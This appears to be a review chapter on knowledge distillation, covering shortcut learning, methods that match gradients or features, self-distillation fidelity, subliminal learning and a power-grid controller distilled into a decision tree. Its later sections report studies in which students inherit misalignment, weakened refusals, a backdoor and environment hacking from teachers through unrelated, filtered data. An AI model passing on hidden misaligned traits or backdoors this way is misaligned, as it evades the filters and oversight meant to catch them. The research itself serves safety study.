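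The bird experiment comes close to meeting the three conditions for a wrong goal. The teacher was right on the new inputs, the student matched it on the familiar ones, and the student's mistakes followed a consistent rule. But it is unclear whether the student could tell waterbirds from landbirds at all. If it had learned nothing about the birds, its failure was one of ability under Shah and colleagues' definition. Testing the student on birds with plain grey backgrounds would help answer this.

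### Testing which cue a student uses

In *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* (2024), Wu, Lubana and colleagues gave a precise meaning to the idea that a model uses one cue and not another. They describe each input as the product of hidden variables, or latents, such as an object's shape and its background. Let z be the values of these latents, g(z) the resulting image and f the model. The model uses mechanism I, a subset of the latents, on that image if

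f(g(z′)) = f(g(z)) for every z′ with z′_I = z_I

In other words, the output stays the same however the latents outside I change. The full set of latents always meets this condition, so the informative answer is the smallest set that does. Under this definition, knowledge has transferred if the student and teacher still give the same outputs after a researcher changes the latents.

To apply the definition, researchers need data whose latents they control. Wu and colleagues combined three cues in one image: a photograph of an object, a picture of clothing with the same class number, and a box of random pixels whose position depended on the class. They trained teachers and students on every combination of these cues and tested each student on every combination, giving 343 results per distillation method. All teachers and students were ResNet-18 networks.

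When the box was present in both training sets, the student learned it to nearly 100% accuracy and largely ignored the photograph. *Distilled Circuits* (2025) cites this work as showing that standard distillation often leads students to rely on spurious correlations instead of the teacher's reasoning. These particular results do not show this, because the teacher had learned the box too. A better example is the student that learned to classify by clothing although its teacher's training data contained no clothing. The teacher could use the box to label those images correctly, and the student could connect the labels with the clothing.

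In Wu and colleagues' second dataset, the teacher had learned only the intended rule. Each input was a string of bits, and the rule was to select the right group of bits and decide whether it contained an odd or even number of 1s. In some of the distillation data, a much simpler calculation on two other bits gave the same answer. The students always learned the intended rule eventually, unless the simple calculation worked on every example. They took longer when it worked more often. This agrees with the compression formula, in which a cue that never fails keeps its advantage however much data the student sees.

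*What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2023) reports that distillation can indirectly transfer properties beyond task performance, such as which changes to an image a model ignores. Similarly, the students of the convolutional digit classifier became somewhat better at classifying shifted digits. Neither result guarantees that a student will ignore a particular cue.

### Matching the teacher's gradients or features

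Wu and colleagues tried two ways of giving the student more information about each input than the teacher's answer. The first, Jacobian matching, also compares how the two models' outputs respond to small changes in the input. The Jacobian J(x) is the table of these responses, one for each pair of output and input pixel. The method adds a penalty to the ordinary distillation loss:

‖J_s(x) − J_t(x)‖²

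Suppose an input consists of two numbers, shape a and colour b, which are equal throughout the distillation data. The teacher outputs a and the student outputs b. Their outputs always match on this data, so the ordinary loss is zero. But the teacher's Jacobian is (1, 0) and the student's is (0, 1), so the penalty on the squared difference between them is 1² + 1² = 2, and training pushes the student towards shape.

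Jacobian matching is closely related to adding noise to the inputs. If ε is small random noise with variance σ² in each input, and the two models' outputs at x already nearly match, then

E‖f_s(x + ε) − f_t(x + ε)‖² ≈ ‖f_s(x) − f_t(x)‖² + σ² · ‖J_s(x) − J_t(x)‖²

The penalty therefore tests the student on inputs slightly different from the training examples, without anyone having to collect them.

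On the images, the method had only subtle effects. It made students less likely to learn cues that appeared only in their own data, but it increased divergence between student and teacher when their training sets differed. On the bit strings, it helped students learn the intended rule faster, provided the simple calculation failed on some examples. A likely limitation is that the Jacobian describes the effect of tiny changes to the input, while replacing a background or flipping a bit is a large change.

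Contrastive distillation instead compares the models' features, meaning the activations just before the output layer. It multiplies each model's features by a learned matrix so that they have the same size, scales them to length one, and takes their inner product a as a measure of similarity. A function called the critic converts this into the probability that both sets of features came from the same image:

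h = exp(a/τ) / (exp(a/τ) + N/M)

Here τ is a temperature, M is the number of images in the distillation data and N is the number of mismatched pairs for each matched one. Training maximizes

E_matched[log h] + N · E_mismatched[log(1 − h)]

which is a lower bound on the mutual information between the two sets of features, up to a constant. The student has to produce features that identify the particular image, and a box that identifies only the class does not suffice for this.

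This method brought students closest to their teachers' outputs. It strongly reduced their reliance on the box when only one of the two training sets contained it, but some reliance remained when both did. It also slowed training and lowered accuracy by around 40%. Wu and colleagues stopped every run after a fixed number of passes over the data, so longer training might reduce the accuracy loss.

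SubDistill, in the last column of the table of wading birds, also uses the teacher's internal activations, but at four layers. At each layer it finds the part of the teacher's activations that matters most for the five birds, then penalizes the squared distance between that part and a rotated version of the student's activations. With digits on half the training images, its students scored 92% to 93%. Matching layers alone was not enough, since three older layer-wise methods scored 24% to 62% when every image had a digit.

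### Paraphrases and weights for language models

Language models can also take shortcuts when judging whether one sentence follows from another. A model may check only whether the sentences share words, and so conclude from "The lawyer was praised by the judge" that the lawyer praised the judge. In *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, Kannangara and Dutta (2026) state that the gap between teacher and student is substantially larger off distribution than on the training distribution. Their results tables don't show the size of this gap because they list only students. The paper also cites ShiftKD, a 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, which found that distillation methods lose substantial accuracy when inputs or correlations change.

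Kannangara and Dutta propose two causes. The student learns spurious correlations in the distillation data, and ordinary distillation gives equal weight to all examples, including those on which the teacher itself follows a shortcut. Their remedy, invariance-weighted distillation, has four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, writes up to five new versions of each training example that change features such as style, length and vocabulary but should keep the correct label.
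2. The teacher labels all K versions of example i, and Dᵢ is its average disagreement with itself over all pairs of versions: Dᵢ = 2/(K(K − 1)) · Σ d(tᵘ, tᵛ), where d measures the difference between two answers.
3. The example gets the weight wᵢ = exp(−Dᵢ/τ), rescaled so that the average weight in each training batch is 1.
4. The student learns from all versions, with wᵢ multiplying the KL term of the loss. The true-label term keeps its usual weight.

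Suppose the teacher is certain of one answer on five versions of an example and of another on the sixth. The teacher's answers then differ completely on five of the fifteen pairs. The measure that Kannangara and Dutta use for classification gives each of these pairs ln 2, or 0.69, so Dᵢ is 0.23. The example keeps 79% of its weight with their default τ = 1, but would keep only 10% with τ = 0.1.

The students were a small DeBERTa model and Qwen2.5-0.5B, each with a larger teacher from the same family. Invariance weighting had the best score on 15 of 16 off-distribution benchmarks. Compared with ordinary distillation, it raised the average by 4.34 points on inference between sentences and by 14.94 points on question answering. However, the results for students that learned from the paraphrases with equal weights show where most of this came from:

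| Task, average of four off-distribution results | Gain from paraphrases alone | Gain from paraphrases and weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Inference between sentences | +2.6 | +4.3 |
| Question answering | +14.5 | +14.9 |
| Finding names | −0.6 | +0.5 |
| Judging sentiment | −2.7 | +0.6 |

The paraphrases account for 97% of the gain in question answering and 60% in inference. On the other two tasks, equally weighted paraphrases made results worse, and unequal weighting turned the loss into a small gain. For sentiment, Kannangara and Dutta used a sharper temperature and a different measure of disagreement to get better results, so that row does not show the default method's performance.

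The ablations, which vary one setting at a time, also give mixed support for the weighting. A very high τ makes all weights nearly equal. With 5,000 training examples for natural language inference, the student scored 53.9% on HANS, a test of word-overlap shortcuts, with τ = 30 and 53.4% with the default, a difference well within the variation between runs. In question answering, lowering τ from 30 to 0.1 raised scores on the two off-distribution tests by 7.6 and 9.8 points. Weighting can therefore matter when the weights differ sharply, but the default barely changed the mix of training examples. On inference, it was equivalent to using 98.6% of them with equal weights.

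The gains in question answering came with losses on SQuAD-v2, the dataset the students trained on. The DeBERTa student's score fell from 70.6 to 51.4 and the Qwen student's from 75.5 to 48.8. Paraphrases without weighting caused almost the same losses. Kannangara and Dutta suspect that the paraphrases shifted the training distribution. Another possibility, which they do not test, is that the students became too willing to answer. SQuAD-v2 includes questions with no answer in the text, so this habit would lower the score there and could raise it on tests with fewer such questions.

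On HANS, where random guessing gives 50% accuracy, the remedy raised the DeBERTa student from 52.3% to 61.5% and the Qwen student from 51.7% to 55.0%, but both still relied heavily on shortcuts.

### What the theorem leaves out

Kannangara and Dutta also prove that their weights reduce the influence of spurious features on training. For each example they split the teacher's probabilities on version e into an average over all versions, π, and a remainder, s. The gradient step then has two parts:

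(π − p) · J + s · J

where p is the student's probabilities and J describes how its logits depend on its weights. They call the first part causal and the second spurious. The ratio of their average squared sizes is

ρ² = Σ wᵢΦᵢσᵢ² / Σ wᵢΦᵢcᵢ²

Here σᵢ² is the variance of the remainder, cᵢ² is the squared distance between π and p, and Φᵢ is the scale of the student's gradient. Giving less weight to examples with a large σᵢ² reduces the numerator. If σᵢ² is independent of the other quantities, the denominator stays the same on average, so the ratio falls.

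The proof is sound, but its assumptions exclude the main danger for a student of an aligned teacher. It assumes that updates to the student do not inherently favour spurious directions over causal ones, but simplicity bias does favour them. It also assumes that the spurious part averages to zero over the paraphrased versions. If no paraphrase changes a shortcut, the shortcut's effect stays in π and counts as causal.

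If the teacher's answers never change between paraphrases, every Dᵢ is zero and all weights are equal. The theorem then does not guarantee any improvement, and the method reduces to distillation on paraphrased data. Weighting can protect a student from an unreliable teacher, but when the teacher is reliable, only the paraphrases can help the student.

Those paraphrases targeted known shortcuts. For inference, the instructions to GPT-4.1-mini included reducing word overlap and breaking syntactic shortcuts, the weaknesses that HANS tests. For names, they included using unfamiliar entities and a social media style, which also distinguish one of the two test sets. The results therefore show that a developer who knows the likely shift can prepare a student for it, but they are much weaker evidence about shortcuts nobody has thought of.

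### Who supplies the missing variation

Every remedy needs information that distinguishes the shortcut from what actually determines the label. In the wading bird experiments, some of this information came from validation images with random digits. Chormai and colleagues used these images to choose the strength of the layer-wise losses and when to stop training. A developer who did not know about the digits could not have built this validation set, and would probably have got worse results from every method, including SubDistill.

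An aligned teacher makes part of the problem easier, because it can label a waterbird on land as soon as someone supplies the picture. Popp and colleagues automated the search for such pictures. Their method, ConfiG, first trains a student on the biased data, then adjusts an image generator to minimize

s_y² + (1 − t_y)²

where s_y and t_y are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for a chosen class y. The result is an image that the teacher confidently assigns to the class and the student does not, such as a blond young man whom the student labels as female. A new student then trains on a mixture of real and generated images.

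ConfiG doesn't require anyone to identify the shortcut in advance. It raised the student's worst-group accuracy from 53.4% to 88.2% on faces, close to the teacher's 91.9%, but only from 13.0% to 39.5% on birds. Ordinary image augmentation, including pasting pieces of one training image into another, reached 36.6% on birds without a generator, and adding ConfiG raised that to 53.1%. The method works only if the generator can produce the missing combinations and the teacher judges them correctly. If the teacher is confidently wrong about a generated image, the search may select that image because the student disagrees with the teacher.

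Raza, Tariq and Son (2026), in *Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer*, use the teacher's training history to look for shortcuts. Networks often learn textures and backgrounds before shapes, so the researchers save a copy of the teacher after 15% of its training and treat the features that it later weakened as probable shortcuts. The student learns to resemble the final teacher and to avoid those features.

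The method improved accuracy over ordinary distillation on 12 of 13 teacher-student pairs, but by at most 1.6 points on image classification. The most heavily compressed student's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 73.1%. Raza and colleagues suggest that a network this small needs some of the simple cues because it cannot replace them with better ones. The method is also likely to miss a shortcut that the teacher never used. For example, the teachers of the wading bird students had learned from photographs without pasted digits, so their early versions would not have learned to rely on the digits.

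## Students with the same architecture as their teacher

In most of the experiments so far, the student was smaller than its teacher or had a different design, which could help explain why it diverged. In self-distillation, the two have the same architecture and size, so the student could match the teacher exactly on every input by having the same weights. Any divergence must therefore come from the distillation data, the optimizer or the student's initial weights.

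### How closely an identical student copies

Stanton and colleagues began with an easy case, distilling LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, into a second LeNet-5. They trained the teacher on only 200 handwritten digits, and it classified about 85% of test digits correctly. With enough extra images of handwritten characters for distillation, the student gave the teacher's answer on more than 99% of test images, so it had copied most of the teacher's mistakes too.

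The same approach worked much less well on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The students were ResNets, deeper convolutional networks named for their number of layers.

| Teacher and student | Agreement on test images | Agreement on distillation images |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, LeNet-5 (digits) | over 99% | |
| ResNet-56, ResNet-56, with 50,000 synthetic images | under 80% | 95% |
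| Ensemble of five ResNet-56s, one ResNet-56 | 86% at best | |
| ResNet-20, ResNet-20 | 77% | 79% |

Training on generated images raised the ResNet-56 student's agreement with a teacher of the same architecture but lowered its accuracy. With little distillation data, the student had been more accurate than the teacher, and copying the teacher more closely brought its accuracy down towards the teacher's. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, and so more accurate than any single student, the generated images raised agreement and slightly improved accuracy.

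Stanton and colleagues then looked for the cause of the poor match. Using larger students barely improved the match, and the problem also appeared with another family of networks, with larger photographs and with film reviews. Changing the images had modest effects. For the ensemble of five, blending pairs of photographs gave the best agreement, 86%, compared with 84.5% for simple flips and crops at the same temperature. Control students that had learned from an unrelated teacher often agreed with the ensemble nearly as much, which means that much of the agreement did not come from copying.

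### An optimizer that misses a known solution

The students also disagreed with their teachers on the images they had trained on. When those images included random rotations, vertical flips and colour changes, agreement on them fell to 60%, even in self-distillation. Yet this mixture produced better agreement on test images than some milder ones. Varied images give the student more information about the teacher but make the loss harder to minimize.

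Longer training helped only a little. After 300 passes over the data, the ResNet-20 student agreed with its teacher on 79% of the distillation images, and after 5,000 passes on 83%. Adam, another common optimizer, did worse. Stanton and colleagues then gave the student a head start by mixing the teacher's final weights with random ones:

θ_student = λ · θ_teacher + (1 − λ) · θ_random

With λ at 0.25 or below, the student still matched the teacher poorly after training. At 0.375, their agreement jumped to nearly 100%. The loss, pictured as a landscape over all possible weights, has many separate valleys, and gradient descent settles in one near its starting point. The teacher's weights lie at the bottom of one valley, but a student that starts from random weights usually ends up in another, whose lowest point has a higher loss.

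This problem differs from underspecification because the student does not even fit the labels. A developer who distills an aligned teacher can at least detect it before release by measuring how well the student agrees with the teacher on the distillation inputs. Stanton and colleagues measured classification on familiar kinds of image, so their results show that a student with the same architecture as its teacher can match it poorly, but not that the student would behave less safely.

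### Students that exaggerate their teacher's confidence

*On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues, 2023) examined whether a student's deviations from its teacher follow a pattern, which average agreement does not show. It compared the probability that each model gave to the teacher's top answer on each input, in more than 20 combinations of model and dataset. On images, when the teacher gave that answer a low probability, the student usually gave it an even lower one. In most of the language tasks, when the teacher gave it a high probability, the student gave it an even higher one. The main exceptions were language tasks in which teacher and student had different architectures.

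Their explanation starts with linear regression. An eigendirection of the data is a direction in which the inputs vary independently of the others, and its eigenvalue λ is large if they vary a lot. Gradient descent learns directions with large eigenvalues first, by the same exponential law that produces spectral bias. After a training time T, the teacher has learned a fraction 1 − exp(−λT) of its final weight in a direction. The student then learns from the teacher's outputs for a time s, so the two fractions multiply:

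student's fraction = (1 − exp(−λT)) · (1 − exp(−λs))

Suppose there are two directions, and unlimited training on the true labels would give each a weight of 1. The teacher and student each train for 10 units of time.

| Model | Weight in strong direction (λ = 1) | Weight in weak direction (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited training on true labels | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Teacher | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Student | 1.00 | 0.40 |

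The student also differs from the teacher at earlier stages of training. When the teacher's weight in the strong direction matched the student's current one, after about 9.3 units of time, its weight in the weak direction was already 0.61, higher than the student's. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that for any two directions with different eigenvalues, if teacher and student have learned the stronger one equally well, the student relies less on the weaker one. They found the same tendency in small neural networks trained on digits.

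Such a deviation can make the student more accurate than its teacher. If the pattern in the weak direction is only noise in the labels, the correct weight there is 0, and the squared error of the weight is 0.40 for the teacher and 0.16 for the student. If the pattern is real and the correct weight is 1, the squared error is 0.14 for the teacher and 0.36 for the student, so the same deviation makes the student less accurate.

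Experiments show both outcomes. When Nagarajan and colleagues gave some CIFAR-100 images wrong labels, the student was even less confident than the teacher on the mislabelled images, and its accuracy was 3% higher. In another test, distillation helped when the teacher had fitted all its training images and hurt when it had fitted only half of them. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that the second teacher had not finished learning some important directions, and that its student learned even less of them.

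None of these experiments included a safety rule, but an aligned teacher's rarely used rules could be weak patterns of this kind. A student with the same architecture might then follow them less firmly than its teacher does, simply because it trained for a limited time on the outputs of a model that had also trained for a limited time. In the linear example, longer training would bring the student's weight up to the teacher's 0.63.

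### When fidelity and accuracy go together

Later work has narrowed the apparent paradox that a student can match its teacher poorly and still perform well. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of students with the same architecture on the same images, one with the teacher's soft labels and the other with the true labels. They varied how much of the teacher's training data the students received. With a tenth of CIFAR-100, the student trained on true labels reached 35.4% accuracy and the distilled student 60.8%. With the full dataset, the figures were 74.4% and 76.5%.

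Across dataset sizes, distillation improved accuracy most where it most increased agreement with the teacher. Lanzillotta and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit is linked to agreement, although students never match the teacher perfectly and do not need to. This fits the earlier results. A student with the full dataset can do about as well as an identical teacher without help, so it gains little from copying. With a tenth of the data, it depends on the teacher for much of what it learns. However, dataset size affects both agreement and the accuracy gain, so the correlation alone does not prove that one causes the other.

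Results for language models are less clear. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled Qwen and Llama models into smaller models from the same families. Distillation improved mathematical reasoning by 10.4% in a student with 0.5 billion parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 7 billion. Agreement with the teacher had no statistically significant correlation with the student's performance on four of six mathematics benchmarks, and a negative correlation on the other two.

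Ramesh and colleagues also compared the written reasoning of teacher and student using BLEU, a score for overlap in wording. The scores had almost no correlation with accuracy either, so a student can reach the right answers without reproducing its teacher's reasoning. BLEU does not distinguish a different method from different phrasing, but a second measure based on similarity of meaning ranked the students almost identically. These results are a reason not to assume that a student whose answers match an aligned teacher's would also make the same decisions as the teacher in new situations.

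A student trained by on-policy distillation may not closely copy its teacher. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reports that when teacher and student start far apart, the student's text drifts further from anything the teacher would write as the text gets longer. Students in such pairs did better when they trained on text sampled once, before distillation began. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) reports that one teacher improved its students even on a set of problems it could not solve at all. Another teacher, trained with the same recipe as the student, did not help even on problems it always solved. The paper attributes these results to students learning the pattern of the teacher's uncertainty rather than its answers.

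### What shared initial weights add

Stanton and colleagues also tried starting the student from the teacher's initial weights, the random values the teacher had before training. This made the two networks' internal activations slightly more alike, but not their answers. The networks agreed on 77.1% of test images, compared with 77.2% when the student started from other random weights.

Shared initial weights can matter much more for behaviour that the distillation data does not cover. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a trait of its teacher from data unrelated to that trait. They explained it with a theorem about a single small training step. The following version, for squared error, is close to the derivation in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026).

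Let teacher and student start from the same weights, and let Δ be the small change that training then makes to the teacher's weights. On any input x, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about J · Δ, where J is the table of derivatives of the outputs at x with respect to the weights. One gradient step towards the teacher's outputs, with learning rate η, changes the student's weights by

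Δ_student = η · Jᵀ · J · Δ

The overlap between this change and the teacher's own is

Δ · Δ_student = η · ‖J · Δ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap is not negative for any x, so the student cannot move away from the teacher. If the teacher's change came from one gradient step on some loss, then to a first approximation the student's step does not increase that loss either. A student with different initial weights has a different J, and its outputs already differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to Δ, so the overlap could be positive or negative.

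A toy network shows why. It has one internal value, g, which starts at 0, and two outputs, a task output equal to 2g and a spare output equal to −g. Training on the task raises the teacher's g to 0.5, so its task output becomes 1 and its spare output becomes −0.5. A student with the same multipliers, trained only to match the teacher's spare output, must also raise g to 0.5. Its task output becomes 1, although it never trained on the task. If the student's spare output is g instead of −g, it must lower g to −0.5 to match the teacher, and its task output becomes −1.

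### Learning to read digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a digit classifier. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment 100 times. Their network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits with the first ten. The student started from the teacher's initial weights and learned to match the teacher's spare outputs, seeing only images of random noise. It then classified 55.3% of real digits correctly on average, where guessing would give 10%. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

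The theorem covers one step, but the student took many. Kitkana and Arora therefore checked at each step whether the change that improved the match with the teacher also improved digit classification. It did on 78% of steps, though the directions that improved each were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. This small overlap was essential for learning to classify digits. When they removed the part of each step that helped with digits, the student's final accuracy was 10.1%, even though its distillation loss fell along almost the same curve as before.

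The two groups of students matched the teacher equally well on the noise images, but only one group could recognise digits. Sharing the teacher's architecture and initial weights biases ordinary gradient descent slightly towards solutions that also resemble the teacher on other inputs, although the training data still underspecify the solution. In this experiment the bias helped students acquire the teacher's ability to recognise digits, so it could also benefit a student of an aligned teacher.

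Li and colleagues add that the effect grows with the number of spare outputs, since three numbers per image can carry only a little information about a large hidden layer. They also explain that noise works better than real photographs because photographs vary in relatively few ways and may not activate the parts of the network that matter for digits, while noise activates all those parts to some extent.

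### Preferences hidden in number sequences

In the language-model version, a teacher with a trait such as a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a filter removed any reference to the trait. A student that started from the same model as the teacher came to prefer owls after training on these sequences. Students trained on a misaligned teacher's numbers, code or written reasoning became misaligned. Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between independently initialized models, which suggested that shared initial weights were necessary. The initial weights here are those of the pretrained model, from which distillation starts.

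Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this more finely with Pythia-160M, a small language model that exists in several variants. They trained teachers to favour an animal, distilled them into students through number sequences, and counted how many students were more likely to name the animal than any student in a control group.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among these students |
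|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same random start, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different random start, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different random start and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Every row is statistically distinguishable from chance, so transfer does not require shared weights, but they make it far stronger and more reliable. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. In the OLMo family, a shared random start mattered less than shared pretraining text. Students with the teacher's random start but different pretraining text beat every control in 37% of cases, compared with 48% for students with a different start and the same text. Tang and colleagues caution that the largest effects between different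 Pythia models often required training so long that it damaged the student's general command of language.

Part of the signal is in how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones that had roughly the same number frequencies, the Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference. The OLMo students acquired only 5% to 36%, so more of their signal lay in the order of the numbers or in how they related to the prompt.

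On-policy distillation with soft labels spread preferences more easily. The student continued ordinary documents in its own words, without mentioning the animal, and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Some of this is ordinary copying, because the teacher assigns a probability to the animal's name even where the name never appears. In a variant that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing animal names from the loss greatly reduced transfer. Some transfer remained when teacher and student came from the same model, but there was almost none from Pythia-160M to a larger Pythia model. This would be expected if the part of the signal that is not explicit in the token probabilities depends on shared weights, although other animal-related words may have stayed in the loss.

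The effect may also work differently in digit classifiers than in language models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the effect in language models to the student learning a steering vector, a fixed shift in its internal activations. When the researchers trained only a digit classifier's bias terms, so that it could learn only such shifts, its accuracy stayed close to 10%.

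### Where inherited misalignment appears

A student can inherit dangerous behaviour from its teacher in the same way as a harmless love of owls. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They made teachers misaligned by training them on bad answers to one kind of request, defined by a topic (medicine, finance or sports) and a task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarizing). Each student started from the same aligned model as its teacher and learned only from harmless prompts.

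The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B students gave coherent but misaligned answers after learning from four such teachers. The teachers gave such answers 83.3% of the time and the original model 6.7%.

| What the student learned from | General prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text, hard labels | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Teacher's text, soft labels | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| Student's own text, scored by the teacher | 67.2% | 24.5% |

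The last row is on-policy distillation. The student never read the teacher's text and received only the teacher's probability for each token the student chose. To test whether the teacher was merely rewarding the occasional bad answer, Askin and colleagues used another model and removed misaligned text before each training step. This discarded 15% to 20% of the student's answers, but the student became just as misaligned as without the filtering.

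The student's inherited misalignment depended more on the teacher's task than on its topic. A Qwen3-14B student whose teacher had learned to tutor badly in medicine gave misaligned answers to 65% of medical tutoring requests and 45% of finance tutoring requests, but to only 26% of requests for sports summaries. Askin and colleagues then had the same teacher supply soft labels for text from another model that had learned to write bad sports summaries. The three rates barely changed, at 62%, 43% and 27%. When the sports model instead labelled text from the medical model, the student gave misaligned answers to only 5% of medical tutoring requests. The teacher's probabilities thus determined which kinds of requests drew misaligned answers, while the prompts affected how much misalignment the student acquired. Mathematics problems transmitted much less misalignment than general prompts, even though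 there were six times as many of them.

These students resembled their teachers more than the visible data would suggest. This danger is the opposite of learning a wrong goal from an aligned teacher, which these students could not have done because their teachers were misaligned.

### Whether good traits carry over

The theorem applies to good and bad traits alike, and reading digits is a useful skill. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports subliminal transfer of two more skills, counting letters and predicting the outputs of a randomly initialized network. It also reports transfer of a backdoor (a hidden trigger for unwanted behaviour) and of a tendency to hack in a simulated working environment. The effect depended heavily on the set-up.

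Askin and colleagues took students that had become misaligned through training on bad answers and distilled an aligned teacher into them, using general prompts. Hard labels, soft labels and on-policy distillation all reduced misalignment to nearly the original model's level. An aligned teacher could also repair a student by supplying soft labels for the same bad answers that had made it misaligned. Distillation therefore restored alignment more completely than it transmitted misalignment, since students of misaligned teachers usually remained less misaligned than their teachers.

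The comparison is biased in favour of good traits, however. Askin and colleagues point out that these models had received extensive safety training before anyone misaligned them, so the aligned teacher may have revived behaviour that was still latent in the student's weights. The researchers also left the aligned teacher's text unfiltered, so much of it probably displayed the good behaviour openly. The experiment shows that an aligned teacher can restore alignment, but not whether one can instil it through unrelated data in a student that never had it.

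The student's earlier safety training also appears to resist change in the other direction. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened the refusals of two teachers to varying degrees and distilled each into copies of its original model, using only harmless prompts. They defined the transfer ratio as

τ = (rise in the student's rate of unsafe answers) / (rise in the teacher's rate of unsafe answers)

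Llama-2 students stayed almost as safe as before even when their teacher gave unsafe answers to 45% of harmful requests. They acquired a substantial share of the change only when the teacher's rate exceeded 90%, with ratios of 0.25 to 0.32. Qwen2.5 students had no such threshold, and their ratio reached 0.61. The initial weights thus make the student receptive to its teacher's hidden traits but also preserve the student's existing behavior, and the balance between these effects depends on the model.

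If good traits transferred at similar rates, a student trained on unrelated data would acquire only part of an aligned teacher's caution. To test this directly, researchers could start from a model without safety training, remove every example of the good behaviour from the distillation data, and measure the same ratio.

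## A power-grid controller copied into a decision tree

Unlike the answers of most students described so far, a controller's actions affect its later inputs. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, copied a neural controller for a simulated power grid into a decision tree. The tree kept the grid running longer than its teacher did, but it appears to base its actions on different information.

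### Relieving overloaded lines

A power line overheats if it carries too much current. Its loading is the current divided by the line's limit. When a line fails, its current takes other routes and may overload other lines, which can eventually black out the grid. Operators can often prevent this cheaply by reconnecting equipment inside substations. *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, 2024) describes a simulated grid in which each substation has two busbars, the conductors that lines, generators and consumers connect to. Within a substation, current flows only between equipment on the same busbar, so moving one end of a line to the other busbar redirects current across the grid.

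Dmitruka and Freivalds used a grid with 14 substations, 20 lines and 219 possible switching actions, simulated in five-minute steps. The teacher was a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for survival and spare line capacity and penalized it for overloads. After 200,000 steps, its choices were still quite uncertain, with the same entropy as an even choice among about four actions.

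For the distillation data, the researchers kept only stressed states, in which at least one line was loaded above 0.85. They labelled each state with three actions drawn at random from the teacher's probabilities, so the same state could have contradictory labels. One student was a decision tree limited to 100 leaves, and the other was a random forest of 100 much larger trees. The researchers measured how often each student's action matched the teacher's most probable action (top-1 agreement) and how often it was among the teacher's three most probable actions (top-3 agreement). They then ran every controller through 100 new episodes of up to three weeks, or 6,048 steps.

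| Controller | Top-1 agreement | Top-3 agreement | Mean survival (steps) | Episodes that lasted three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | | | 1,584 | 3 |
| Neural teacher | | | 3,884 | 37 |
| Decision tree | 78.3% | 99.9% | 4,728 | 59 |
| Random forest | 63.3% | 93.8% | 4,728 | 59 |

The forest agreed with the teacher much less often than the tree did, but the two students' total survival over all 100 episodes differed by only two steps. Agreement with the teacher was therefore a poor predictor of how well a student would run the grid.

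### What the agreement score measures

One leaf of the tree covers 89.6% of the samples and always gives action 147, which rearranges substation 8. The other leaves cover only 10.4%, so they can contribute at most 10.4 points to the top-1 score. If the test states fall into the leaves in the same proportions, at least 67.9 of the tree's 78.3 points come from this single answer. A controller that always chose action 147 would then agree with the teacher at least 67.9% of the time, more often than the forest. (This assumes that the leaf does not divide further below the three levels that the paper draws.)

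A high top-3 score is even easier to achieve. Most of the smaller leaves give action 67, which rearranges substation 3, and these two actions were by far the teacher's most frequent. If both are nearly always among the teacher's three most probable actions, a student can score close to 100% without learning when to use each one. The scores are therefore a poor measure of how well the student handles rare states, where a wrong action may matter most.

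Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the contradictory labels lowered the forest's score. A leaf that covers many states outputs their most common label, which tends to be the teacher's most probable action. The forest's trees have about 950 leaves each, so they can fit more of the random variation in the labels.

Choosing the same action in nine states out of ten may also change the grid less than it seems to. De Jong and colleagues point out that setting a substation to a given arrangement has no effect if it is already arranged that way. If action 147 works like this, the tree may leave substation 8 unchanged most of the time.

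### Busbar positions instead of line loadings

The main finding is that the students relied on different inputs than their teacher did. The teacher's most important input was the loading of line 11, and its most important group of inputs was line loadings. For both students, the most important input was the busbar that element 8 was connected to, and the most important group was busbar positions.

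Dmitruka and Freivalds compared the models by permutation importance. To calculate it for one input, a researcher shuffles that input's values among the recorded states, leaves everything else unchanged, and measures how much the model's score falls:

importance of input j = score on the original data − score after shuffling input j

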